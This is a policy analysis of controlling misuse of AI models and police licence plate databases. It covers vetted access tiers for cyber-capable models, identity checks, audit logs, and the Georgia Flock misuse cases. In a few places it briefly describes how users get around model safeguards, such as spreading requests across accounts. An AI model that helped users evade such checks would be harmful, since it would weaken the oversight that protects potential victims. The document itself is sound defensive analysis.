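Providers reduce this danger by starting with milder measures. A harmless question that triggers Fable 5's classifiers still gets an answer from Opus 4.8, and cloud companies can ask an operator for an explanation before suspending it. Anthropic says that stored traffic helps it identify and reduce false positives. This is plausible, because a request that looks suspicious on its own may look innocent when read with the rest of the conversation. But OpenAI decides appeals against its own bans, so a user who thinks a ban was a mistake must persuade the company that imposed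 it.

More data will not always settle such a dispute. A reviewer at an AI company may read every request from a firm that tests computer security and still not know whether the owner of the target system agreed to the test.

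## The view that access should be narrowed before anyone uses it

On the preventive view, someone should decide who may use a powerful AI system or database, and for what, before the first request or search. For example, an AI company that cannot tell whether a security firm has permission to test a particular computer system could ask before letting the firm use its model.

The main argument for narrowing access in advance is that an audit comes too late to undo some harms. A police department can dismiss an officer who looked up a former partner's car, but the officer still knows where that person parks at night. If a model has written working attack code, the attacker still has the code after the account is closed.

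Narrower access also leaves fewer records to review. According to the Institute for Justice's *IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026), "cj", "stolen" or "inv" was the reason given for nearly a third of 230,000 licence plate searches in Norfolk, Virginia, over two years. One officer repeatedly typed "la la la la" and nobody noticed. If it takes five minutes to compare a search with its case file, checking all 230,000 would have occupied about five people full-time. If stricter rules had prevented three-quarters of the searches, one or two people could have checked the rest.

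### Least privilege and structured access

Security engineers call the basic rule *least privilege*, which means each user gets only the access a task needs. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) applies it to staff who handle a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Only people who need the weights would have access, and only while they need it. A dedicated team would keep looking for access it could remove.

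Under the same rule, a detective investigating a local burglary might get access to the county's cameras until the case closes. An expiry date also limits access sprawl, since forgotten accounts stop working on their own.

A model's abilities are harder to divide up than a set of cameras. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, proposed that developers keep their models on their own servers and give users controlled access, much as a keycard opens only certain rooms. The controls should prevent harmful uses and stop users from escaping the limits by altering or copying the model.

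Shevlane argues that publishing only part of a model cannot prevent misuse while still allowing good use, because anyone who knows enough to use the model well also knows enough to misuse it. As a compromise, Microsoft researchers published DialoGPT, a chatbot whose answers were often offensive, without the code that produced its text. Users could do nothing with the model until they found substitute code online, and then they could use it without restriction. A developer also cannot take back a published file, but it can withdraw an ability from a model on its own servers.

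Keeping the model there lets the developer control who uses it as well as the software itself. Shevlane gives the example of a developer that does not want its model to diagnose illnesses. It could leave medical text in the training data and refuse access to anyone who plans to use the model for diagnosis. The developer would then need to find out who its users are and what they plan to do with the model.

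### Identity checks borrowed from banking

Banks already vet customers to combat money laundering and terrorist financing. American banks must form a "reasonable belief" that they know each customer's true identity. They ask for government ID, check lists of suspected terrorists, and investigate riskier customers more closely, for instance by finding out who really owns a company.

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that companies renting out computing power run similar checks, but only on customers using enough of it to train the most advanced models. They preferred this to relying on export bans, because a cloud company can cut off a customer at any time, while a government cannot recall an exported chip.

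Google DeepMind's paper describes a review for people who want a model with dual-use abilities, meaning abilities with both beneficial and harmful uses:

1. The company decides which uses justify access.
2. The applicant submits a statement of intended use, as many universities require for dual-use research.
3. The company checks the applicant's identity and perhaps their past requests.
4. After approval, the company compares the user's requests with the stated purpose and looks for warning signs, such as a sudden rise in activity or a new account owner.

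The last step means the company still has to monitor approved users, but it can now judge their requests against a stated purpose. The paper also includes a warning from finance. When banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in one day, some customers split larger sums across days and accounts, much as an attacker might spread requests over 30 software firms. Lawmakers eventually made the splitting itself a crime.

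*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that identity checks can keep access more open, because a provider can serve scientists and cut off anyone who tries to get around the safeguards. This works better if the provider can offer different versions of a model. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) tested a training method that isolates abilities in fields such as virology and cybersecurity, so that a provider could match each version to the user's needs. The largest model tested had 5 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

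### Vetted access in late 2026

Under *vetted access*, a provider lets only applicants it has checked use a more capable or less restricted system. OpenAI and Anthropic offer it for cybersecurity, where defenders often need to do the same things as attackers.

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme has two tiers. Daybreak Blue makes some general models less likely to refuse security work, such as analysing malware. Daybreak Red extends this to newer models and adds models specialised for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, approval for Blue covers only the authorised person or service, the organisation and project, the model, and the product used to access it. Red requires separate approval, and GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI classifies as "Critical" for cybersecurity, requires a further approval.

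Applicants may have to describe their organisation, its security skills and the work they plan to do. OpenAI also considers how much an applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. Buying a contract does not guarantee approval. After approval, the normal safeguards stay on until an administrator enables Daybreak and the user turns it on for a request.

Anthropic initially limited access to Claude Mythos Preview to roughly 50 organisations in April 2026, then announced about 150 more in June, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing*. It wanted defenders to fix weaknesses before attackers had similar models. In November it released Mythos 5.2, the less restricted counterpart of Fable 5.2, to vetted security and life sciences users.

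Since October, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers, all of which include Mythos models. In the table, penetration testing means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Responding to attacks, analysing malware | Penetration testing, writing attack tools | Testing critical systems such as power grids |
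| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None |

An individual must show a physical photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number, and attests that it uses safeguards such as multi-factor login. A company's own red team, the staff who test its defences by attacking them, must also show evidence of its skills and of the company's security programme. The team must confirm that someone with authority over each system approves every test in advance, although Anthropic still depends on the team to do this.

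The programme also limits how widely access spreads within an organisation. If an organisation using Anthropic's developer console exceeds its limit of 75 or 25 users, all its workspaces lose the special access until it is back within the limit. The lowest tier is less strict, because approval on Anthropic's Team plan covers every user in the organisation, including people who do no security work.

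Neither company's approval lets an operator pass the access on to customers. Anthropic requires separate approval for each service offered to clients, and in early December it was not yet accepting applications for products that let customers prompt the model directly. When use is internal only, all the end users are the operator's own staff. Approval also does not permit attacks on anyone else's systems or include zero data retention by default.

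Customers can still benefit from a model without using it directly. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest risk comes from direct access, because a malicious user can try to steer the model. Anthropic therefore planned for partners to build products that run Mythos in the background and return only a specific result, such as a software patch, so that customers cannot ask it for an attack.

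### A judge's approval and shorter retention

Civil liberties groups want a judge to approve searches of the vehicle movements stored in licence plate databases. An officer would have to justify the search to someone outside the department before seeing any results, rather than only typing a reason into the search form.

EFF argues that the lack of a warrant requirement has encouraged police to run searches over minor matters. School police in Buford, Georgia, ran more than 375 searches between January 2025 and March 2026 to check whether pupils lived in the district. That was over half of all their licence plate searches, and some covered more than 5,800 networks. EFF also found 26 agencies that had used the system for noise complaints. Many of these searches followed departmental practice, so internal auditors might not have objected to them.

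The US Constitution's Fourth Amendment protects people against unreasonable searches, but courts disagree about whether it covers plate databases. In January 2026, a federal judge upheld Norfolk's use of Flock cameras, which had recorded the two plaintiffs' cars 475 and 325 times in four months. He reasoned that separate pictures at different places could not track "the whole of a person's movements", Courthouse News reported. Dan Haley, Flock's chief legal officer, said that more than 30 courts had found that using such cameras is not a search, according to GlobeNewswire's *Federal court in Norfolk, VA upholds constitutionality of license plate recognition technology* (2026).

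Five months later, in *Chatrie v. United States*, a robbery case involving phone location records, the Supreme Court ruled that police conduct a search when they get a person's location history from a company. UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) explains that a 2018 ruling had covered days or months of phone records, while *Chatrie* concerned only a few hours. This weakens the argument that a plate database is harmless because it records only part of a journey.

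On 1 October, Judge Sara Hill in Oklahoma relied on Chatrie to throw out Flock evidence in a drug trafficking case. She wrote that the searches were "approaching dragnet-type law enforcement practice" (Smalley, 2026, *Oklahoma judge's Flock ruling shows the power of Supreme Court's digital evidence decision*). Her ruling does not bind other courts, and Flock expects a higher court to overturn it. Frank (2026) reported in November, in *Courts Are Undecided As To Whether Police Need Warrants*, that an Ohio court had ruled that police do not need a warrant.

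Searches would also reveal less if nationwide lookup stayed off unless a department had a particular need for it, and if sightings were deleted sooner. The ACLU's *Schmidt v. Norfolk* criticises the combination of interconnected databases and inconsistent retention periods, which exposes the movements of people not suspected of a crime.

In August, The Washington Post reported 20 billion scans a month. At that rate, keeping every scan for 30 days means storing about 20 billion at any one time, compared with under 5 billion for seven days and about 4.6 million for ten minutes. If scans were deleted within minutes, cameras could still check passing plates against a list of stolen cars, but police investigating a crime could no longer search earlier scans. A seven-day limit would keep much of that ability, but it would barely hinder an officer who looks up the same car every night.

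Police can delete old sightings and still keep the audit log, but an AI company cannot as easily delete a customer's secrets and keep the evidence of misuse, because a single prompt may contain both.

### Delay and exclusion

Police may not have time to get a warrant when someone has kidnapped a child. Defenders of warrants reply that the law already allows for emergencies. *U.S. Supreme Court Rules Geofence Warrants Are 'Searches' Under the Fourth Amendment* (Glenn, 2026) notes that police can act without a warrant under a recognised exception. A harder case is an ordinary investigation in which police have a description of a car but no suspect. They may lack the evidence for a warrant until they have made the search. In Chatrie, police had a warrant for data on the phones near a robbery, and the Supreme Court left a lower court to decide whether it was reasonable.

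AI companies cannot review every applicant during an attack. Anthropic's general models can still help fix known weaknesses, and an applicant for a higher tier gets any lower tier it qualifies for while it waits. A hospital that applies before an attack may lose no time, but one that learns of the restriction only during one may have to wait two days.

Some defenders cannot get the access they want. In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* reported that many had met high refusal rates across leading models. Individuals, however talented, cannot apply for the higher tiers at either OpenAI or Anthropic. A small testing firm without recognised credentials can apply for Anthropic's Red Team Access only if it has been registered for a year and has at least two certified testers.

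*Asymmetry by Design* (2025) warns that such restrictions can leave defenders worse off than attackers, who may steal a model or use a freely available one that is nearly as good. It proposes wide access to low-risk abilities, managed access to riskier ones, and access to the most dangerous ones for only a few defenders. Even at the strictest level, developers could let outsiders work in a supervised environment or give them less capable tools. Anthropic's background products follow a similar idea, and in August the company announced $35 million in credits for open-source security. These measures should help a hospital that needs its software repaired, but do less for an independent researcher who wants to study a new kind of attack.

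### The power to choose

Shevlane also raised the objection that his proposal concentrates power in AI developers, who may choose users for commercial reasons and answer to nobody for their choices. He replied that publishing a model would not share this power. It would let everyone use the model but give them no say over how others use it, and the greatest benefits might go to those who are already powerful. For example, employees cannot use their company's surveillance software to monitor their boss. Shevlane suggested sharing the power by having governments or independent bodies set the rules for access.

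The vetting programmes of 2026 only partly follow that suggestion. Anthropic may withdraw access at its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. It may also refuse an organisation because of the country where the organisation operates or because its customers are mostly military or police, according to Anthropic's October account of the programme. Such refusals may be sensible precautions, but an applicant cannot always avoid them by behaving well.

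The US government helps review every application for Specialized Access. This provides a check from outside the company, but it also gives one government influence over who can test critical systems in other countries. When Anthropic withdrew Mythos 5 in June under the export control directive, even approved partners lost the model for reasons unrelated to how they had used it. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* records that the company later restored access for "a set of US organizations" after the government approved.

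## The view that outsiders should inspect the records

Supporters of outside inspection point out that finding misuse can hurt both police departments, which may face lawsuits and bad press, and their suppliers, which may lose a customer. In August 2026, Chandler, Arizona, cancelled its Flock contract after a police employee allegedly misused the data, according to the Institute for Justice. These risks can weaken oversight even if nobody hides anything, because departments and suppliers may look less hard for misuse than they could.

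A police sergeant in Lincoln, California, checked 15 randomly selected searches for an audit. In *Biannual Flock Audit*, Goin (2026) told the police chief that all 15 had a legitimate purpose, although two lacked a case number. If one search in 1,000 were improper, a sample of 15 would have about a 1.5% chance of including an improper search.

The person searched for has more reason to inspect the records, but usually never learns of the search. The woman in the Braselton case had a mechanic check her car three times for trackers. Her former boyfriend, the police chief, then told her he had looked up her plate. He said he had done it only once, and she believed him. Months later she found a website that listed hundreds of his searches over about 13 months, The Washington Post reported.

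### Logs released under public-records law

American public-records laws let people request a police department's documents, including its Flock logs. Because a department's network log covers other agencies' searches of its cameras, one release can reveal activity across the country. Suncoast Searchlight's *How we analyzed the Flock license plate reader data* (2025) describes how reporters studied the Florida Highway Patrol by analysing more than 4 million searches in logs from Danville, Illinois.

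Requesters can also ask for a department's list of sharing partners and its event log, which records changes such as new users and new sharing links. These files help outsiders see how widely access has spread, because a search log doesn't show accounts that nobody has used yet.

In November 2026, Secure Justice's *NorCal ALPR Audit Pt. 1* examined logs from ten Californian police agencies. Federal or out-of-state agencies had searched the licence-plate data of nine of the ten, although state law bars Californian police from sharing it with them. They made 34.6% of the 1.9 million outside searches of Rohnert Park's data. The tenth agency, Napa, had released only one month of logs, from outside the three years Secure Justice had asked for.

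Departments decide much of what requesters see. In its 2025 guide to records laws, quoted by Have I Been Flocked?, Flock advises departments to consider redacting plates, reasons and case numbers. Flock's contract with Johnston, Iowa, gives the company at least ten days to ask a court to block the release of confidential information, according to van Pelt's *Flock vs. FOIA*.

The logs that some departments publish without a request contain even less. In 2024 a Flock employee told a Californian police chief that there was "nothing the public can gain" from such a log, because it gave only the date, camera and reason. In October 2025 Flock began letting departments remove the reasons and case numbers too.

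### Have I Been Flocked?

Cris van Pelt created Have I Been Flocked? to make released logs searchable. In October 2026 the site listed about 243 million searches and 4.7 million plates. A driver can enter a plate and see any recorded searches for it, with whatever details the released logs include.

A match means only that someone with access to Flock searched for the plate, not that a camera saw the car or that police suspected the driver. Finding no match is weak reassurance, because many departments release nothing and some logs arrive years late.

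The site's total number of searches is approximate. Its software computes a fingerprint from the text of each record so that it can recognise identical copies of one search from two departments. If one department shortens "Investigation" to "Inv", the fingerprints differ and the site counts the search twice. The site also misses any search that is not in a released log.

Van Pelt's *Secret Searches* found 1.9 million distinct records of apparently national searches for June 2025, while the fullest single log contained about 383,000. It concluded that no log was complete and that different logs described the same search differently. Van Pelt's *The More the Logs Change, the More the Oversight Stays the Same* also reported that 3–7% of records changed between daily downloads. Van Pelt campaigns against Flock, but anyone with copies of the same log downloaded on different days could check whether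 its records changed. If this is right, outsiders cannot assume that a log will stay the same after they download it.

### State audits and independent auditors

Public officials can sometimes get information that volunteers cannot. In 2025 the Illinois Secretary of State's office audited Flock's data sharing, using a sample of 12 local police agencies. It found that US Customs and Border Protection had access to Illinois cameras, in violation of state law. Citizen Newspaper Group's *Giannoulias’ Audit Finds License Plate Reader Company in Violation of State Law* reports that the access came through a pilot programme Flock's leaders had not known about.

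The Minnesota Legislature's *13.824 Automated License Plate Readers* requires every police agency that uses plate readers to arrange an independent audit every two years, and the results are public. The auditor must check how the agency uses the data and whether it deletes them on time. The law does not specify how many searches the auditor must examine, and it lets the agency choose the auditor.

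In Minneapolis, the city auditor's office had direct access to the police system, so it did not depend on redacted logs. The City of Minneapolis's *Certificate of Audit Summary Report by Governing Body* (2026) found that the police had complied with the law in 2023 and 2024. But the public report does not state how many searches the auditors checked or whether they compared any with case files. The oldest activity they reviewed was three years old by the time they reported.

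St. Cloud used a private firm, Rampart Audit, which also found compliance. The local radio station KNSI reported that the firm advised supervisors to check any plate that officers had searched more than once. That would be a better test for stalking than reviewing 15 randomly chosen searches.

Civil grand juries in California are panels of residents that can inspect local government. The San Mateo County Civil Grand Jury's *Is Our Flock of ALPR Cameras Properly Tended?* (2026) examined whether agencies with licence plate readers followed state law and their own policies.

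### Notice to the person searched

If police had to notify drivers after searching for their cars, drivers would learn of the searches without having to suspect them first. American wiretap law has a similar rule. A judge must have the people named in a wiretap order notified within 90 days after the order ends, but can postpone the notice for good cause. No federal law governs plate readers, and some women told The Washington Post that they learned of the searches for their cars only when internal investigators called.

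The ACLU of Georgia recommends a more limited right for people to request the data held on plates registered to them. This would help someone who already had suspicions. But the response would expose misuse only if it included who had searched for the car as well as where cameras had recorded it.

Notice can also reach the wrong person. Suppose a woman asks the police for protection from her husband, and an officer searches for the car they share. If the car is registered to him, a letter to the owner could reveal that she has gone to the police. A notice law would need exceptions to protect victims as well as open investigations.

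### How two organisations collect cases

For one analysis, EFF used records requests to obtain logs of more than 12 million searches that over 3,900 agencies made between December 2024 and October 2025. It then looked for searches whose logged reasons mentioned protests.

EFF also asks some departments to explain what it finds. In an analysis of derogatory terms for Romani people, EFF dropped one agency after learning that the word in the agency's log was a person's name. It also left out most uses of "Romanian", since including them could have inflated the count. In Davidson, North Carolina, the police chief told EFF that a search labelled "Employment Background" was actually about a possible violation of a protective order.

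This method gives a minimum count of the times officers recorded a particular reason. It misses officers who gave a false or vague reason, and about a fifth of the searches in the protest analysis had vague reasons. Not every match is improper, since some of the protest searches concerned threats against protesters.

The Institute for Justice starts with cases that are already known. Its database gives each incident's place, date and type, with a link to the original source. Sources for these cases include news reports, court files and internal police investigations. The group also gets evidence, including the Norfolk search records, through its own lawsuits.

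Case files can reveal misuse that a log would not. The Utah broadcaster KSL obtained internal affairs records about a detective who was dating a woman and had searched for her estranged husband's car. The detective had entered the number of a real but closed case, so an outsider with only the log would have seen an ordinary search.

The database listed 197 incidents in early September 2026. That count includes camera errors that led police to stop innocent drivers, and it often counts each officer in the same case separately, so it does not measure how common misuse is. Some entries are dated by the first improper search and others by the arrest, so the monthly totals cannot show whether misuse is rising.

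More than 60 of the 197 incidents were in Georgia. Officers there have faced a specific charge of misusing a plate reader, whereas Idaho's attorney general told The Washington Post that such misuse is not a standalone crime in Idaho. Georgia may have more misuse, or its authorities may pursue and publicise it more. An outsider would need a random sample of searches and access to the case files behind them to estimate the real rate of misuse.

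### What outsiders can require of AI companies

Public-records laws generally do not cover an AI company's logs. OpenAI and Anthropic publish reports about misuse they have stopped, but they choose the cases. Readers cannot examine the requests behind a report or find out what the company missed. When an operator has zero data retention, even an official inspector may have no text to read.

The European Union's AI Act requires "high-risk" AI systems to log events automatically. This category includes many tools used in hiring, credit scoring and policing. Suppliers and the organisations that use these systems must keep any logs they control for at least six months, and regulators can demand access.

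The rules are most detailed for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits. Their logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input produced a match and who verified the result. These logs resemble police audit logs but have no field for the reason for the search.

The EU has postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems used in the listed fields, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products covered by EU safety law.

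The Act covers some customer misuse; for example, a regulator could use the logs to investigate an employer that used a hiring system unlawfully. But a general AI model does not become high-risk just because someone could misuse it, so these logging duties would not normally apply when a criminal asks a coding assistant for malware. Separate rules require companies with the most capable general models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Those incidents could include harm caused by a customer, but the company would again write the report.

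The US companies Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. The commitment is voluntary, and minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). It is therefore unclear whether the auditors will have to check how the companies detect misuse by customers. Even if they do, an auditor could approve a company's procedures without reading any customer's requests.

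### Protecting investigations, victims and trade secrets

Releasing logs carelessly could harm people. 404 Media's *Police Unmask Millions of Surveillance Targets Because of Flock Redaction Error* reports that at least four police departments released Flock logs without redacting anything. One file contained more than 700,000 searches from June 2025, with plates next to reasons such as "homicide" and "fugitive". A suspect could use such a file to find out that police were looking for a car. The logs also included crime victims' plates.

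The reason and case number fields can also contain private details. The Have I Been Flocked? article *Flock Tells Customers to Disable Nationwide Lookup* described an entry with someone's name, date of birth, phone number and criminal history. EFF also had unredacted logs but did not publish them because they could expose the people police had searched for.

Flock responded by trying to get Have I Been Flocked? taken offline. A contractor told the site's web hosts that the site endangered police officers, but Cloudflare, one of the hosts, found insufficient evidence of a violation. Langley told the police chief of Staunton, Virginia, that activists were turning public records into "a weapon". The chief replied that residents were asking legitimate questions and called this "democracy in action", 404 Media reported.

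Van Pelt (2025) reports in *Flock Decides Cops Can't Be Trusted with Cop Data* that in December 2025 Flock removed plate numbers and officers' names from the network logs that departments receive. The change stops a careless department from exposing the targets of other departments' searches through these logs, but it also prevents departments from spotting repeated outside searches for the same car.

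Flock could have replaced each plate with a code that stays the same from search to search. An inspector would then see that one officer had looked for one car every night, without learning whose car it was. The codes would need to be random or depend on a secret key. There are only about 176 million possible plates with three letters and four digits, so a computer could quickly run them all through a public formula and reverse the codes.

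Delayed release also protects investigations, because police can withhold an entry until the case closes. But the delay can also hide a stalker's searches. If logs had stayed secret for a year, the woman in Georgia could not have seen any of the chief's searches until a year after the first one. An independent auditor could read the full log immediately while the public waits for a redacted copy. The ACLU's proposal would keep plate data secret but make logs of officers' stated reasons public, except where they concern active investigations.

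Redaction is harder for AI prompts, which can mix trade secrets with evidence of misuse. Publishing the exact rules for flagging requests could help attackers evade detection. A company could instead publish how many accounts it flagged, reviewed and banned, and how many bans it reversed on appeal. An outside auditor could check those figures against a random sample of cases, though this would let another person read customers' confidential text.

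## Do audit logs catch and deter misuse?

Police sergeants, providers and outside overseers usually work from an audit log. Langley told The Washington Post that Flock can make sure officers know that "if you use this tool, you will be held accountable". That is true only if the log records the misuse and someone reads it and recognises what happened. To be deterred, officers must also expect this to happen. Police databases now record most searches well, but there is much less evidence that anyone reads the records, and hardly anyone has measured whether they reduce misuse by deterring officers.

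### What the logs record

Thirty years ago, many logs could not show who had made a search. *National Crime Information Center* (Ekstrand, 1993), a report to Congress from its audit office, the General Accounting Office, describes the FBI's national database of wanted people, stolen vehicles and criminal histories. More than 500,000 people at over 70,000 agencies could use the database, mostly through state systems. In 17 of the state systems, the log identified only the computer terminal. Some users typed "XYZ" in the identity field or skipped it with the space bar. One officer used a court's terminal to hide his identity, and investigators caught him only because the person he had looked up complained.

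Flock's logs tie each search to a named account, which is a large improvement, but an account can stay active after its user leaves the job. *Flock camera abuse allegations mount after company rolls out audit tool* (Croft, 2026) reported the arrest of a former employee of the sheriff's office in Effingham County, Georgia. The Georgia Bureau of Investigation accused him of using the office's system more than 60 times in three weeks, all after he had left.

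A good audit log is most useful once somebody suspects misuse. Logs showed that Michael Steffman, the police chief of Braselton, had run roughly 600 searches for the licence plates of his former girlfriend and her teenage daughter. The searches for the woman's car spanned about 13 months, with dozens in some weeks and many between midnight and 4 a.m. She asked for a restraining order in August 2025, but a judge refused because she could not prove that the abuse was continuing. According to The Washington Post, she could not get the records that would have shown the surveillance as it happened. The sheriff's office later referred the case to the Georgia Bureau of Investigation, which arrested Steffman that November, after the evidence had been in the log for over a year without anyone acting on it.

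### Who reads them

In Ekstrand's telephone survey of 54 agencies that oversaw access to the FBI database, 25 said they examined logs only during audits due every two years. The FBI did the same. Officials blamed staff shortages and the volume of use, which had reached about 1.2 million transactions a day. Agencies had to keep logs of criminal history searches for only one year, so an audit every two years could miss half the period it covered.

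FBI officials described the most significant case of misuse they knew of. The log contained the transactions, but the FBI learned of the scheme from an anonymous tip, after someone mailed a federal agency a price list for government information. Investigators then used the log to uncover a network of insiders.

Some agencies read their logs more often, and a few found misuse that way. A monthly review in one state exposed an officer who was running background checks on job applicants for a well-known company. A weekly review elsewhere caught a police dispatcher looking up her fiancé's political opponents. The agencies reported these cases themselves, and Ekstrand's team did not verify them.

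Little had changed by 2016, when the Associated Press' *Across US, Police Officers Abuse Confidential Databases* described misuse of criminal history and driver records. Carol Gibbs, who administered databases for the Illinois State Police, said that if an agency made 10,000 queries in a month, her office could not tell which were improper unless someone complained. A Denver police spokeswoman said her department investigated only after a complaint, according to Nextgov's *Denver Police Officers Consult Criminal Database for Dates, Other Personal Issues*. Most people never learn that an officer has looked them up, so a department that waits for complaints will miss nearly all officers who keep their improper searches secret.

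### What the counts measure

Nobody has a national count of police database misuse. The Associated Press came closest for its period by requesting records from all 50 states and about three dozen large police departments. California required agencies to report their own misuse investigations, and EFF's *The California Attorney General’s Office Says It’s Finally Taking Database Abuse Seriously* reports the 2017 results. The Washington Post used police and court records, and some of its cases first appeared in the Institute for Justice's list.

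| Source | Period | Count | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ekstrand | Fiscal year 1992 | 159 incidents detected by 12 state agencies | 32 of the 54 agencies kept no statistics |
| Associated Press | 2013–2015 | More than 325 firings, suspensions and resignations, and more than 250 milder penalties | Some states and departments gave no usable records |
| Denver's independent monitor | Ten years, reported in 2016 | 25 officers punished | The department waited for complaints |
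| EFF | 2017 | 143 violations in California | Agencies investigated themselves |
| The Washington Post | Reported in August 2026 | At least 50 officers charged or accused, with Flock used in 46 cases | Covers only cases that came to light |

In 26 of The Washington Post's cases, investigators or prosecutors said officers had spied on wives, girlfriends, former partners, those women's new partners or women they wanted to meet. The older counts include milder conduct. The Associated Press tried to exclude harmless violations, such as new employees looking themselves up in training, but could not always tell which ones were harmless.

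All these figures include only the misuse that agencies discovered, so they depend on how hard each agency looked. One agency found 100 of the 159 incidents in Ekstrand's count, perhaps because its users were unusually dishonest or perhaps because it was better at finding misuse.

California and Minnesota have reported very different levels of apparent misuse. Californian police and other public safety staff used the state's network about 2.8 million times a day in 2017, with roughly one reported violation for every seven million uses. In Minnesota, a 2013 legislative audit found that over half of the 11,000 law enforcement users of a driver database had made searches that appeared questionable. The figures are not directly comparable, because California counted violations and Minnesota counted users with questionable searches, many of which may have been proper. The Minnesota audit also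 examined how everyone used the system, while California relied on what agencies chose to investigate.

Getting more agencies to report misuse does not ensure that they look for it, since a department that never reads its logs can honestly report that it investigated none. In California, only 704 agencies, about 53%, initially filed their misuse figures. After the state attorney general's office tightened its rules and pursued the others, 1,285 did so, or 98%. Even then, agencies in 29 of the state's 58 counties reported no misuse investigations for 2017.

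Officials' impressions are no substitute for evidence of how often misuse occurs. Ekstrand's team interviewed 54 officials in 1993, of whom 41 thought misuse was a problem to "some or little extent" and 12 thought it was no problem. Many could offer no evidence for their view. Flock's claim that misuse is rare also lacks evidence.

### Georgia after the new tool arrived

In April 2026, Flock released Audit Assistance, which alerts supervisors to searches that look unusual for their department. A wave of firings and arrests followed in Georgia that summer. The release created something close to a natural experiment, because researchers can compare results in the state before and after it.

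Some of the cases are directly linked to the software. In August, Savannah fired six police department employees after the software identified potential misuse, according to the city's mayor. Flock also credited the software in July when police in Albany, Georgia, fired five officers. WSB-TV's *5 ex-Georgia police officers charged in misuse of license plate reader data* (2026) reported charges against five former officers that month, who may be the same people.

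Other departments found their cases through audits, without saying publicly whether Flock's tool had prompted them:

- Fayetteville fired three officers whom it accused of looking up their own plates or those of people they knew, according to Abusaid and Rolfes (2026), in *3 more Georgia police officers fired over alleged Flock camera misuse*.
- DeKalb County suspended eight employees for breaking department policy, and had neither fired nor charged any of them by early August.
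- In Conyers, the GBI arrested a police dispatch supervisor after an audit and accused her of using Flock more than 30 times between April and July for purposes other than police work.
- Hall County's sheriff fired deputies after an audit that ended in early September.

Several of the accusations concerned old searches. In August, the GBI arrested a former Polk County officer and accused her of improper searches in 2024 and 2025. She had worked for a regional drug task force and had used the Cedartown police department's account with Flock, so the log of her searches was held by a department that did not employ her. The GBI did not say that Audit Assistance had flagged her.

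If investigators are right about such cases, some misuse had been in the logs for a year or more before anyone acted. The likely explanations are that nobody reviewed those searches, that a reviewer passed them, or that a supervisor knew and kept quiet. A department's statement before 2026 that it had found no misuse therefore deserves less weight than it once did, particularly if the department cannot show how it checked.

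Local officials drew opposite conclusions from the firings. Savannah's mayor, Van Johnson, wrote that "the safeguards worked". CBS News' *Georgia sheriff criticizes Flock after audit ends with deputies fired* reported that Hall County's sheriff thought law enforcement had failed as a profession and that Flock had "failed from the beginning". Both can be partly right, because the software apparently found misuse that people had missed, but only after officers had seen where someone had driven.

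Georgia provides weak evidence of the tool's effect. The tool arrived while journalists were exposing misuse and residents were protesting at council meetings, which gave mayors and sheriffs a reason to order audits with or without new software. Georgia also has a specific charge for misusing plate readers, which makes arrests more likely there. Nobody has compared departments that switched on the tool with similar ones that did not. The rise in cases is not enough to tell whether misuse rose, or what share of all misuse the tool finds. It is also too early to tell whether officers will now behave differently.

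### Atlanta's 79 searches

The Atlanta police, Georgia's largest force, had announced no cases of their own when the wave of cases began. In August 2026, at the mayor's direction, they assembled a team to look for unauthorised use of Flock (Abusaid, 2026, *Amid growing scrutiny, Atlanta police look to root out Flock misuse*). The team examined 115,578 searches made since January and flagged 79 (0.07%) for further investigation. The city stressed that a flag did not mean an officer had broken a rule (Abusaid, 2026, *Flock audit finds dozens of questionable searches by Atlanta police officers*).

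In September, the police chief expected to finish investigating the 79 searches within 60 days. On 18 November, the department expected to need up to 60 more days, according to 95.5 WSB's *Atlanta police audit finds majority of Flock searches complied with policy* (2026). That would extend the investigation to mid-January 2027. As of 18 November, the public still did not know whether any of the 79 searches was improper.

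The department also announced that the other 99.93% of searches complied with policy and training. The audit seems unable to support that claim. Comparing 115,578 searches with their case files would take about 9,600 hours at five minutes each. The audit lasted a month, so the department would have needed around 60 people working on it full time. More likely, the team used some filter to pick out suspicious searches and did not look closely at the rest, so some of the 99.93% could still be misuse.

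McDonough, a smaller Georgia city, did finish its review. Flock's tool flagged 32 searches by McDonough officers from January to July 2026, and the department cleared all of them, according to WSB-TV's *Police tighten Flock camera policy, one chief says* (2026). All 32 may have been false positives, or the department may have been too lenient with its own officers. It is impossible to tell which without an outside review. The chief still tightened the rules and introduced weekly reviews.

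### Why most flags may be false

Even a good detection system can produce mostly false alarms when misuse is rare. Nobody knows Atlanta's *base rate*, the share of all searches that are misuse, so suppose for illustration that it is 0.05%, or one search in 2,000. Suppose also that a system flags 80% of improper searches and 1% of legitimate ones.

Of Atlanta's 115,578 searches, about 58 would then be misuse. The system would flag 46 of those and miss 12. It would also flag 1,155 of the roughly 115,520 legitimate searches, or 1%. A supervisor would receive about 1,200 alerts, of which one in 26 would be actual misuse.

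The share of flags that are correct is *db* / (*db* + *f*(1 − *b*)), where *b* is the base rate of misuse, *d* is the share of misuse that the system detects and *f* is its false positive rate. When *b* is tiny, this share depends heavily on *f*, as the table shows for the same searches.

| False positive rate | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 46 | 1,155 | 4% |
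| 0.1% | 46 | 116 | 29% |
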